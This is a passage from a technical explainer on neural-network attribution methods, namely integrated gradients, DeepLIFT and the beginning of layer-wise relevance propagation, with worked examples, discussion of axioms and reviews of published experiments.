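h′(α) = Σ (xi − x′i) · ∂S/∂xi

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of h′ from 0 to 1 is h(1) − h(0), which is S(x) − S(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the attributions. This sum therefore equals S(x) − S(x′), so the method is additive.

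In the saturating example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the input to the ReLU is 1 − 2α. This input is positive until α = 0.5 and negative afterwards, so both derivatives are 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, and each averages 0.5 over the path. Each pixel differs from its baseline by 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5, and the total is 1, which equals the change in y.

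Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that continuity everywhere and differentiability almost everywhere don't guarantee additivity. Cantor's staircase function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0. This doesn't happen with common networks because they are Lipschitz continuous, meaning the score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the picture. Lerma and Lucas prove additivity for such functions, provided that the score is differentiable at almost every point of the path.

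That last condition can fail for max(x1, x2), which networks use in max pooling. The function has a kink wherever x1 = x2, so its partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the integrated gradients are undefined. Software still returns an answer, but it depends on how the function is written. If the software treats the ReLU's derivative at zero as 0, ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives all the credit to x2, while the equivalent ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives it all to x1. Exact ties are probably rare in photographs, except in areas of uniform colour.

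Attributions can also change abruptly near ties. At (1, 0.99), x1 is the larger input along the whole line and gets the entire score of 1, while at (0.99, 1) x2 gets it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that in networks with ReLU or max functions the attributions may fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the input, so a tiny change to a picture can greatly change its map. It also proves that the attributions are Lipschitz continuous if the network's gradient is.

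### Computing the integral

For a real network, a computer replaces the integral with an average over m pictures:

1. Make the pictures x′ + (k/m)·(x − x′) for k = 1, 2, …, m.
2. Run each one through the network and compute the gradient of the score with a backward pass.
3. Average the m gradients, pixel by pixel.
4. Multiply each pixel's average by xi − x′i.

The network needs no modification, and the passes can run in batches. Comparing the sum of the attributions with S(x) − S(x′) shows whether the number of steps, m, is large enough. Usually 20 to 300 steps keep the error within 5%, but Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a machine translation system because the network was highly nonlinear.

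In the saturating example, the error shrinks as the number of steps grows. With ten steps, the gradient is non-zero only for the pictures at α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. (At 0.5 the ReLU receives exactly zero, where its derivative is usually set to 0.) Each pixel gets 0.4, so the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 50 steps, each pixel gets 0.48, and the total of 0.96 is within 5% of 1. With a single step, the method is the same as gradient × input and gives zero.

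*Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes integrated gradients as satisfying the Sensitivity axiom and implementation invariance as the number of steps goes to infinity. The limit matters for the Sensitivity axiom, which can fail with a single step. Implementation invariance holds for any number of steps because the average uses only gradients.

Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, approximates the integral with 50 steps by default, according to its *Integrated Gradients* page. It places them by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced points with different weights to integrate smooth functions more accurately. It can also return the difference between the two sides of the additivity equation.

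### Saturation along the path

In the saturating example, the second half of the path contributes nothing because both derivatives are zero there. In a trained network, the derivatives are rarely all zero where the score is flat. A flat score means that h′(α) is close to zero, but h′(α) is a sum over all the pixels, and large positive and negative terms can cancel. A flat stretch of the path can therefore contribute almost nothing to the total attribution while adding a lot to the attributions of individual pixels.

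Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured saturation in three image networks, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs and a baseline of zero, which is a uniform grey in their normalised images. For each photograph, they found the point on the path where the logit had covered 90% of its rise from the baseline to the input. On average, this point was 28% of the way along the path for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. They then integrated the gradients separately before and after this point.

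By additivity, the pixel values from the late stretch sum to only 10% of the score difference. But their L2 norm was about 2.5 times that of the values from the early stretch for Inception-v3, and more than 1.7 times for the other two networks. For Inception-v3, even the values from the stretch after the score had covered 99% of its rise had a norm 1.6 times that of the values from everything before it. The complete map was therefore more similar to the late part (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the early part (0.63).

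The late part also seems worse. Miglani and colleagues reset pixels to the baseline value in order of their attribution, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two score curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates pixels that matter from pixels that don't. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the early part, 0.249 for the complete map and 0.157 for the late part, and the order was the same for the other networks. The early maps also changed least when the researchers added small perturbations to the image.

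This is good evidence that saturated stretches add noise, but the gain from leaving them out is modest. The test may also favour the early part, because resetting pixels brings a picture closer to the grey baseline, and the early gradients come from pictures near that baseline.

The choice between logits and probabilities also matters here. If p is the probability of the class, its gradient contains the logit's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p), plus terms from the other logits. This factor approaches zero as p approaches 1, so it can shrink the gradients late in the path when the prediction is confident. This does not happen if the probability levels off at 0.6, where the factor is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the score and the size of the gradient along the path, so that users can see how much of a map comes from saturated stretches.

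*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reaches a similar diagnosis and gives an example where the gradient at α = 0.02 alone produces an excellent explanation, judged by eye. Other methods, such as Guided IG and *IG2* (2024), change the path to avoid the flat stretches.

### Path methods and cost sharing

Changing the path doesn't threaten additivity, since the fundamental theorem of calculus applies to any sufficiently smooth route from the baseline to the input. If γ(t) is the picture at time t, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, pixel i gets

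∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xi (γ(t)) · γi′(t) dt

Sundararajan and colleagues call the methods in this family path methods. Integrated gradients is the one with a straight path.

The path can change the shares a lot. Lerma and Lucas use the function x1·x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). If we draw the path in a unit square with x1 on the horizontal axis, the share of x1 is the area under the path and the share of x2 is the area above it. The straight line gives each input one half. The curve x2 = x1² gives one third to x1 and two thirds to x2. If the path raises x1 all the way before x2 moves, x2 gets everything.

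Economists studied the same problem much earlier, in cost sharing. Several participants each demand some quantity from a joint project, and the total cost, which is a function of their demands, must be divided among them. In the method Aumann and Shapley published in 1974, each participant pays their demand multiplied by its average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels. Replacing cost with score and zero demand with the baseline gives integrated gradients.

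Sundararajan and colleagues used this connection to argue that their method was not an arbitrary choice. From a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004, they concluded that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy additivity, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then used symmetry to choose among the paths. The function x1·x2 is symmetric in its inputs, so both should get the same share at (1, 1), but the curve x2 = x1² gives them unequal shares. For any path on which one of two equal features gets ahead of the other, their proof constructs a function that behaves like a product while that feature is ahead and is constant elsewhere. The path then gives the lagging feature a larger share of this function's output.

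Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledged one competing method, the Shapley value, which switches the features one at a time from baseline to input, in every possible order, and averages the results. For n features, it is an average of n! path methods. It satisfies the same axioms as integrated gradients but can give different attributions, for example on min(x1, x2). It requires too much computation for images. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so even a single order requires 10,000 runs of the network. Many of the intermediate images would also be unlike anything in the training data.

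### Problems with the uniqueness claims

Both steps of this argument have gaps. Lerma and Lucas found one in the use of symmetry, which constrains the path only for features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Most pairs of pixels in a photograph have different values, so the axiom doesn't apply to them. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight for equal features and bends for unequal ones. For x1·x2 at (1, 0.5), their path gives about 0.23 to x1 and 0.27 to x2, whereas the straight line gives 0.25 to each. They admit that the example is artificial and see it as no reason to abandon the straight line.

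Lundstrom and colleagues identify a more basic problem with the appeal to Friedman's theorem. In cost sharing, a larger demand never lowers the total cost, so Friedman considered only functions that never decrease and methods that never assign negative shares. He also required the cost function to be continuously differentiable. A network's score can fall as a pixel gets brighter, its attributions can be negative, and a ReLU isn't differentiable at zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to networks, and they show that the claim based on it is false.

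Their counterexample uses a path that doubles back, as the function x1·x2 can illustrate. Along the path, x1 rises from 0 to 1, then x2 rises to 1, x1 falls to 0, x2 falls to 0, and both rise to 1 again in the same order. The shares still add up to 1, but x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 2. This path method satisfies all four axioms. Yet x1·x2 never decreases as either input rises from 0 to 1, so every path that moves each input steadily towards its final value gives non-negative shares, as does every average of such paths.

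Lundstrom and colleagues exclude these cases by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the score, no feature may get a negative attribution. For continuously differentiable functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with additivity, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, in which no feature moves backwards. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max functions wherever the attribution exists and almost none of the paths run along kinks. This restores most of the original claim, but the class includes the Shapley value and many other methods besides integrated gradients.

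Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that several stronger sets of axioms do single out integrated gradients:

- **Symmetry and affine scale invariance**, among methods that use one monotone path. Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions alone. We can therefore rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, which makes all the features equal, and symmetry then forces them to advance together.
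- **Proportionality**, together with linearity, additivity, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. If the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input must get a share in proportion to its size. In the saturating example at (1, 3), this means 0.25 for x1 and 0.75 for x2.
- **Symmetric monotonicity**, together with linearity, additivity and dummy. If feature i's derivative in one network is never larger than feature j's derivative in another, then i's attribution per unit of change from the baseline can't be larger than j's. Networks with ReLUs also need non-decreasing positivity, or a version of the axiom that works without derivatives.
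- **A rule for products of powers**, together with a continuity condition. When the score is x1¹⁰⁰·x2 and the baseline is zero, x1 gets 100/101 of it and x2 gets 1/101, in proportion to the exponents. The Shapley value would give each of them half. This result applies to smooth functions that have convergent Taylor series.

The last result does not cover ReLU networks, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn connect them to the smooth case. They replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, and show that the attributions approach those of the original network as softplus approaches ReLU, provided that the path avoids the kinks.

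Unlike the original claim, these theorems are sound, but they are only as persuasive as their least familiar axioms. Proportionality is natural when several people invest dollars in the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less sensible for machine learning. Symmetric monotonicity is easier to accept for pixels, though it nearly assumes the answer because it already ties attributions to derivatives. Affine scale invariance is reasonable, but symmetry also needs a restriction to a single path, which excludes the Shapley value by assumption. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method and suggest using the axioms to decide when integrated gradients is appropriate.

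### Reweighting the path

If some stretches of the path are noisier than others, one could keep the straight line and give those stretches less weight. Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, multiply the gradient at stage α by a weight g(α) before integrating. Implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and symmetry all survive, because g is the same for every feature and every network. Additivity generally does not. The attributions now sum to the integral of g(α)·h′(α), which falls short of the score difference by

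∫₀¹ (1 − g(α)) · h′(α) dα

This is zero if g is 1 wherever the score is changing, but with other weights it is zero only by coincidence. The early stretch that Miglani and colleagues isolated corresponds to a weight of 1 up to the 90% point and 0 after it, so its attributions add up to 90% of the difference. Dividing the map by its total would restore the sum but break linearity, because the divisor would depend on the network.

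Kamalov and colleagues used the weight g(α) = e^α, which gives more influence to gradients at the end of the path, near the input, where Miglani and colleagues found the noisiest gradients. In the saturating example, each pixel then gets √e − 1, or about 0.65, so the two shares add up to 1.30 for a score of 1. Kamalov and colleagues tested this weight on a network that sorts brain scans into four stages of dementia, and report that the maps highlight clinically meaningful regions. They judged this by looking at the maps, after clipping the attributions to reduce visual noise, and did not compare them with maps from ordinary integrated gradients.

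Their paper lists sensitivity among the properties that still hold, but the proof covers only the dummy axiom. The Sensitivity axiom can fail. Suppose only one pixel differs from the baseline, and the score rises by a large amount early on the path and falls by a smaller amount later. A weight that favours the later part of the path can make the two effects cancel, so the pixel receives zero attribution even though it raised the score overall.

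Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, derive a special case of the same formula in a different way. They draw baselines at random from the line between the original baseline and the input, compute integrated gradients from each one, and average the results. A gradient at stage α contributes only when the sampled baseline lies before α, so its weight is the probability of drawing such a baseline. If all points on the line are equally likely, this weight is g(α) = α. One weighted sum over the path can replace the random sampling, and it takes the same amount of computation as ordinary integrated gradients.

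These attributions add up to the score minus the average score of the sampled baselines, which can be a small part of the original total. In the saturating example with uniform sampling, the average score along the path is 0.75, so the pixels get 0.125 each, or 0.25 together. The total is smaller because the score rises early in the path, where the weights are smallest. Miglani and colleagues found the same early rise in Inception-v3, so the reduction could be large for photographs too.

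In return, Kamalov and colleagues claim greater stability. They model the gradient along the path as a signal plus white noise, and prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance of the attributions to a third. Simulations on three functions of three variables, with artificial noise added to the gradients, gave variance ratios between 0.33 and 0.34. But smaller weights shrink the signal as well as the noise. For a linear function, uniform sampling halves every attribution but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to about 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attributions.

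## DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's activation on the picture with its activation on the baseline, which they call the reference, and divides the score difference among the pixels in one backward pass. Integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds of gradient computations per picture because it follows the score along the whole path from the baseline to the picture, while DeepLIFT uses only the two ends.

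### Differences and multipliers

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the baseline through the network and record every neuron's activation.
2. Run the picture through the network and compute each neuron's difference from the baseline run, Δt = t − t⁰, where t⁰ is the recorded activation.
3. At every neuron, divide its difference among its direct inputs, using the rules below. If input x gets a share C of Δt, its multiplier is m = C/Δx.
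4. Chain the multipliers backwards from the score to the pixels, and multiply each pixel's result by its difference from the baseline.

A multiplier resembles a partial derivative, except that it describes a finite change instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also chain like derivatives. If x affects z through the neurons y1, y2 and so on, then

m(x→z) = Σ m(x→yj) · m(yj→z)

This makes the method additive for the whole network if it is additive at every neuron. When we multiply both sides by Δx and sum over all the inputs, the inputs' contributions to each yj add up to Δyj. Multiplying each Δyj by m(yj→z) and adding the results gives Δz.

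### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers the weighted sums in fully connected and convolutional layers. For y = b + Σ wi·xi, the difference is Δy = Σ wi·Δxi, so each input's share is wi·Δxi and its multiplier is the weight wi. The bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so DeepLIFT assigns none of the score to it.

The Rescale rule covers non-linear functions of one input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. That input has to receive the whole difference, so for y = f(x) the multiplier is

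m = Δy/Δx = (f(x) − f(x⁰)) / (x − x⁰)

When x is very close to its baseline value, this ratio is numerically unstable, and Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative instead.

In the saturating example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the ReLU's input falls from 1 at the baseline (0, 0) to −1 at (1, 1), and its output falls from 1 to 0. The Rescale multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, although the derivative at (1, 1) is zero. The weights before and after the ReLU are all −1, so each pixel's multiplier is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Each pixel changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients.

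The rule also removes the jump at a threshold. For y = ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0, an input of 10 + ε raises the output by ε, so the multiplier is ε/(10 + ε) and x receives an attribution of ε.

Additivity can still mislead when the score is a probability. Suppose a sigmoid converts the logit x1 + x2 into a probability, and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, so x1 gets almost 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is still almost 1, but x1 gets only about 0.25, even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the logit instead of the probability. For softmax classifiers, they suggest subtracting a pixel's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class. This also cancels any function added equally to every logit, the ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret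 described, but the map then explains the difference between the class's logit and the average logit.

### Rescale as a backward pass with average slopes

The multiplier Δy/Δx is the average slope of f between the neuron's baseline input and its actual input. Ancona and colleagues used this to prove that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation with one substitution. The usual chain rule takes every route from a pixel to the score, multiplies the weights and the slopes of the non-linear functions along it, and adds up the products. Rescale replaces each slope by

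g = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

where z is the neuron's weighted sum for the picture and z⁰ is its weighted sum for the baseline. The last step multiplies each pixel's result by xi − x′i. A programmer can therefore implement Rescale by overriding the gradient of each activation function, without writing new layers.

Rescale approximates integrated gradients in a single backward pass by averaging each slope along a route separately and then multiplying the averages. Integrated gradients instead multiplies the slopes along each route at every point on the path and then averages the products. The two methods give exactly the same result when every route passes through at most one non-linear function. The input to that function then changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so the function's average slope over the path equals its average slope between the two ends.

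DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can disagree in deeper networks because DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive neurons, while integrated gradients averages the product of their slopes, which usually gives a different result. If one neuron is active only in the first half of the path from baseline to input and the next only in the second half, no gradient passes through both, yet both average slopes can be positive. In tests, Ancona and colleagues found the two methods highly correlated except in networks that multiply activations.

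### Two inputs that need each other

Agreement with integrated gradients is not always an advantage, according to Shrikumar and colleagues, who think both methods mishandle the smaller of two numbers. A network can compute this as

min(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the score is 1. On the straight path from the baseline, x1 is always the smaller input, so the derivative is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). Rescale gives the same attributions. The ReLU's input falls from 0 to −2 while its output stays at 0, so its multiplier is 0 and x2's attribution is 0.

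RevealCancel, a third rule, handles this case differently by treating positive and negative contributions separately. It splits the change in the ReLU's input into a positive part Δx⁺, here 1 from x1, and a negative part Δx⁻, here −3 from x2. The positive part's share of the output is its average effect when added before and after the negative part:

Δy⁺ = ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

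Δy⁻ = ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative part.

In the example, adding 1 before −3 raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, and adding it afterwards has no effect, so the average is Δy⁺ = 0.5. Adding −3 first has no effect, but adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0, so Δy⁻ = −0.5. The two parts cancel, leaving the ReLU's output unchanged, but DeepLIFT still passes both back to the inputs. Since the network subtracts this output from x1, x1 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x2 gets −(−0.5) = 0.5.

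The Shapley value also gives (0.5, 0.5). In either order, changing one input from 0 to its actual value leaves the minimum at 0, and then changing the other raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5.

Shrikumar and colleagues call the (1, 0) answer misleading because it hides that both inputs matter. Sundararajan and colleagues, comparing integrated gradients with the Shapley value on the same example, regard the preference as somewhat subjective. There is a case for (1, 0), since x1 limits the score and raising x2 from 1 to 3 doesn't change it. But if the aim is to explain why the score is 1 instead of 0, equal shares seem better, because setting either input to 0 would reduce the score to 0. Equal shares are also more stable. If x2 drops from 1.01 to 0.99 while x1 stays at 1, Rescale moves all the credit from x1 to x2, but RevealCancel barely changes.

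RevealCancel treats all the positive contributions to a neuron as one player and all the negative ones as another, so it doesn't generally compute the Shapley values of the individual pixels. When every contribution has the same sign, RevealCancel reduces to Rescale. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 0.5), with a baseline of zero, both rules assign 1/3 to x1 and 1/6 to x2, which sum to the output of 0.5. The Shapley value of each input is 0.25, since neither activates the neuron alone.

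RevealCancel can also assign contributions at a neuron that does not fire. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 10 receives +12 from some inputs and −5 from others. The total of 7 is below the threshold, so the output is 0 and Rescale assigns 0 to every input. RevealCancel assigns +1 to the positive inputs and −1 to the negative ones, because the positive inputs would have activated the neuron on their own. If activity below the threshold is noise, Rescale is preferable.

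### Digits and simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, using a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy. The task was to erase pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its contribution to the target class from its contribution to the original class. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of the 784, and measured how far the log-odds shifted towards the target class. They repeated this on 1,000 test images of the original digit.

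DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted the log-odds more than gradient × input, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well with five steps as with ten, so more steps would probably not have helped. It also did about as well as gradient × input, which led Shrikumar and colleagues to suggest that saturation and threshold jumps are uncommon on MNIST. The experiment therefore supports RevealCancel but gives little evidence for the advantages of finite differences that motivated DeepLIFT. It also tests only conversions that erasing can achieve. Turning a 3 into an 8 would require adding white pixels, but the black background pixels get no attribution when the baseline is black.

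Their other experiment used simulated DNA, so they knew where the relevant features were. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each of two motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained one network on three yes-or-no tasks: whether GATA1 was present, whether TAL1 was present, and whether both were. The baseline set every position to the expected frequency of each letter.

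For each sequence, they found the five closest matches to each motif and added up the attributions within each match. A good method should give a TAL1 match a high value for the TAL1 task and a low value for the GATA1 task, with higher values for closer matches. For the task that requires both motifs, matches to both should get high values, and these should be higher in sequences that contain both motifs.

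Guided Backpropagation, multiplied by the difference from the baseline, gave TAL1 matches positive values even for the GATA1 task. Both this method and gradient × input produced values that rose abruptly at a certain match strength and barely varied among stronger matches, much as one would expect from neurons with thresholds. In the task requiring both motifs, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a total of zero or less, even though both motifs were present. Applying RevealCancel to the fully connected layer fixed this.

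Unlike on MNIST, using RevealCancel in every layer made the maps noisier. The best combination used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is because the convolutional neurons act as motif detectors, so their input is mostly noise when they don't fire. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it doesn't provide a general way to choose the rule for each layer of a new network in advance.

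### DeepSHAP and current software

The 2016 preprint, *Not Just a Black Box*, had only the Linear and Rescale rules, and most software still implements only these. Captum's *Deep Lift* page says the library supports only Rescale, which it describes as comparable in quality to integrated gradients and much faster. kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the original code repository, also implements RevealCancel, but its documentation explains that the rule is hard to implement by overriding gradients, the method most other libraries use. Someone who runs "DeepLIFT" today is therefore probably using the Rescale version, which assigns (1, 0) in the min example and did worse in the digit experiment.

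DeepSHAP, one of these other implementations, comes from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who developed SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value. On ordinary layers its backward pass is the same as Rescale, but it can use several baselines for one input and average the resulting attributions. The averaged attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score of the baselines. Speed matters more with DeepSHAP because each additional baseline requires another set of attributions. According to *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, a guide to the genomics library tangermeme, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP are so closely related that people commonly call them DeepLIFT/SHAP.

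*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes DeepLIFT as an efficient approximation of SHAP values. With the Rescale rule, that approximation can be poor. In the min example, Rescale assigns x1 twice its Shapley value and x2 zero.

### Products and maxima

The Rescale rule assumes that each non-linear function has one input, but a product of two activations has two. In Ancona and colleagues' example, ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), take the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The two factors are 2 and 1, so the score is 2. The average slopes of the ReLUs are 2/3 and 1. At the product, their version of DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative, which for each factor is the value of the other. The attributions are

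x1: 3 · (2/3) · 1 = 2

x2: 1 · 1 · 2 = 2

The attributions total 4, twice the score, because each factor gets credit for the whole product. Integrated gradients gives about 1.33 and 0.67, which add up to the score of 2.

DeepSHAP restores additivity with a rule for products based on Shapley values. In this example, the rule gives each factor half the product, so each input gets 1. Another approach, which kundajelab's documentation describes for text networks, treats one factor as a fixed weight and assigns the whole product to the other. The choice matters for gated recurrent networks and for attention layers, which multiply activations and now also appear in many image classifiers.

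Max pooling causes a milder problem. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how best to handle it, and the usual solution is to pass everything to the largest input, as the gradient does. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 0 for the baseline and 1 and 4 for the image. Their maximum rises by only 1, from 3 to 4, but the second neuron gets a contribution of 4 because its own activation rose by 4. This can't happen when all the neurons in a pooling window have the same baseline activation, as they normally do for a uniform black image, except near the edges. It can happen with a non-uniform baseline, although kundajelab has not found it to be a serious problem in practice.

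### Two networks for one function

DeepLIFT isn't implementation invariant, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed with these two networks:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks give the same output for every input. If x1 is at least 1, then ReLU(x1) − 1 equals ReLU(x1 − 1), so the outer ReLUs receive the same number. If x1 is below 1, neither outer ReLU receives a positive number, so both outputs are 0.

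At (3, 1) the score is 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0. In f, the inner ReLUs output 3 and 1 unchanged, so their multipliers are 1. The outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule therefore gives 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2.

In g, the output of ReLU(x1 − 1) rises by 2 as x1 rises by 3, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Rescale therefore attributes 3 · (2/3) = 2 to x1 and −1 to x2. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks because the outer ReLU is active only on the second half of the path. In g, that ReLU's input falls below zero before rising to 1. Rescale uses only the endpoint values, 0 and 1, so it does not account for the dip and treats the neuron as active throughout.

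RevealCancel happens to give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but it isn't implementation invariant either. Replacing an input x2 with 2·x2 − x2, using a separate neuron for each term, doesn't change the network's score. But it enlarges the positive and negative totals that RevealCancel uses, which can change the attributions.

Someone explaining one trained network has only one set of DeepLIFT values, so the disagreement between f and g never arises directly. Many changes to a network's form are also harmless. For example, merging two consecutive linear layers into one leaves the multipliers unchanged, because the Linear rule multiplies the same weights either way. The failure matters more when people compare maps from different training runs or architectures, since the maps may differ even when the scores are the same.

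Still, the same effect can occur inside a single network. If a network subtracts g from f, its score is always zero, but Rescale gives −0.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2. Training is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation. Partial cancellation is more plausible, and Rescale may then give a pixel a positive or negative share that depends more on how the network is wired than on any effect the pixel has on the score.

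## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output neuron's score back to the pixels as relevance, dividing it at every neuron. Unlike DeepLIFT, it does not need a second run of the network on a baseline.

Bach and colleagues leave open how to make each division. They call the relevance that passes from a neuron to one of its inputs a message, and impose two constraints:

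1. The messages from a neuron to its inputs add up to that neuron's relevance.
2. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it from the layer above.

In the example network, the output neuron takes input from neurons 4, 5 and 6, which take input from neurons 1, 2 and 3. Neuron 3 feeds neurons 5 and 6, so its relevance is the sum of the two messages it receives from them. Adding up all the messages between two layers by sender gives the upper layer's total relevance, and adding them up by receiver gives the lower layer's. The two totals are equal because both count the same messages, so the full score reaches the pixels whatever rule determines the individual messages.

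### One neuron under different rules

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, which contribute 6, 2 and −3 to its weighted sum. Each contribution is the input's activation multiplied by its weight. The bias is zero, so the sum is 5, and the layers above have given the neuron a relevance of 10. The basic rule, also known as LRP-0 or the z-rule, divides this relevance in proportion to the contributions:

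message to input i = (contribution of i / weighted sum) · relevance of the neuron

The messages are 12, 4 and −6, which add up to 10. The third input gets negative relevance because it lowered the neuron's activation. If the neuron's relevance were −10, every sign would flip, since an input that excites a neuron counting against the class also counts against the class.

The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution were −7.9, the weighted sum would be 0.1 and the messages would be 600, 200 and −790. The ε-rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a constant ε to a positive sum and subtracting it from a negative one. With ε = 1, the messages shrink to about 55, 18 and −72, but their total falls from 10 to 0.9 because the ε term absorbs the rest. A very large ε absorbs nearly all the relevance.

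The αβ-rule stabilises the division differently, by treating positive and negative contributions separately. In Bach and colleagues' notation, the message to input i is

(α · positive contribution of i / sum of positive contributions + β · negative contribution of i / sum of negative contributions) · relevance of the neuron

where α + β = 1. β must not be positive if inhibiting inputs are to count against the neuron. Bach and colleagues illustrate conservation with α = β = ½, which here would give the third input +5, because a negative contribution divided by a negative total is positive. Later papers reverse the sign of β, so LRP-α2β1 means α = 2 and β = −1 in the original notation. LRP-α1β0 ignores negative contributions altogether. When the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, it is the same as the z⁺-rule, which keeps only positive weights.

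The γ-rule is a compromise between the basic rule and LRP-α1β0. It multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing, so negative contributions still count, but for less. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches LRP-α1β0. For the neuron with contributions 6, 2 and −3, the rules give these messages:

| Rule | Input 1 (+6) | Input 2 (+2) | Input 3 (−3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
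| Basic | 12 | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| ε = 1 | 10 | 3.3 | −5 | 8.3 |
| α1β0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 |
| α2β1 | 15 | 5 | −10 | 10 |
| γ = 0.25 | 10.7 | 3.6 | −4.3 | 10 |

Message size helps explain why some maps are noisier than others. Under the basic rule and α2β1, large positive and negative messages offset each other, which over many layers can scatter strong red and blue pixels across the map. LRP-α1β0 never amplifies relevance, because each message is a fraction of the neuron's relevance between 0 and 1. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

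LRP-α1β0 gains this stability by dropping negative contributions, so it can't show evidence against a class when used throughout a network. Ancona and colleagues found such evidence in their tasks. When they removed pixels with negative attributions from a handwritten digit, the score rose. Dropping negative contributions can also make maps for different classes look alike.

### A rule for the pixels

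Pixels need a rule of their own because black is a value like any other. A neuron in the first layer may respond to darkness, but a black pixel with value 0 contributes nothing to its weighted sum. The z^B-rule uses the fact that pixel values lie between a lowest value l and a highest value h. It replaces each contribution x·w with

x·w − l·w⁺ − h·w⁻

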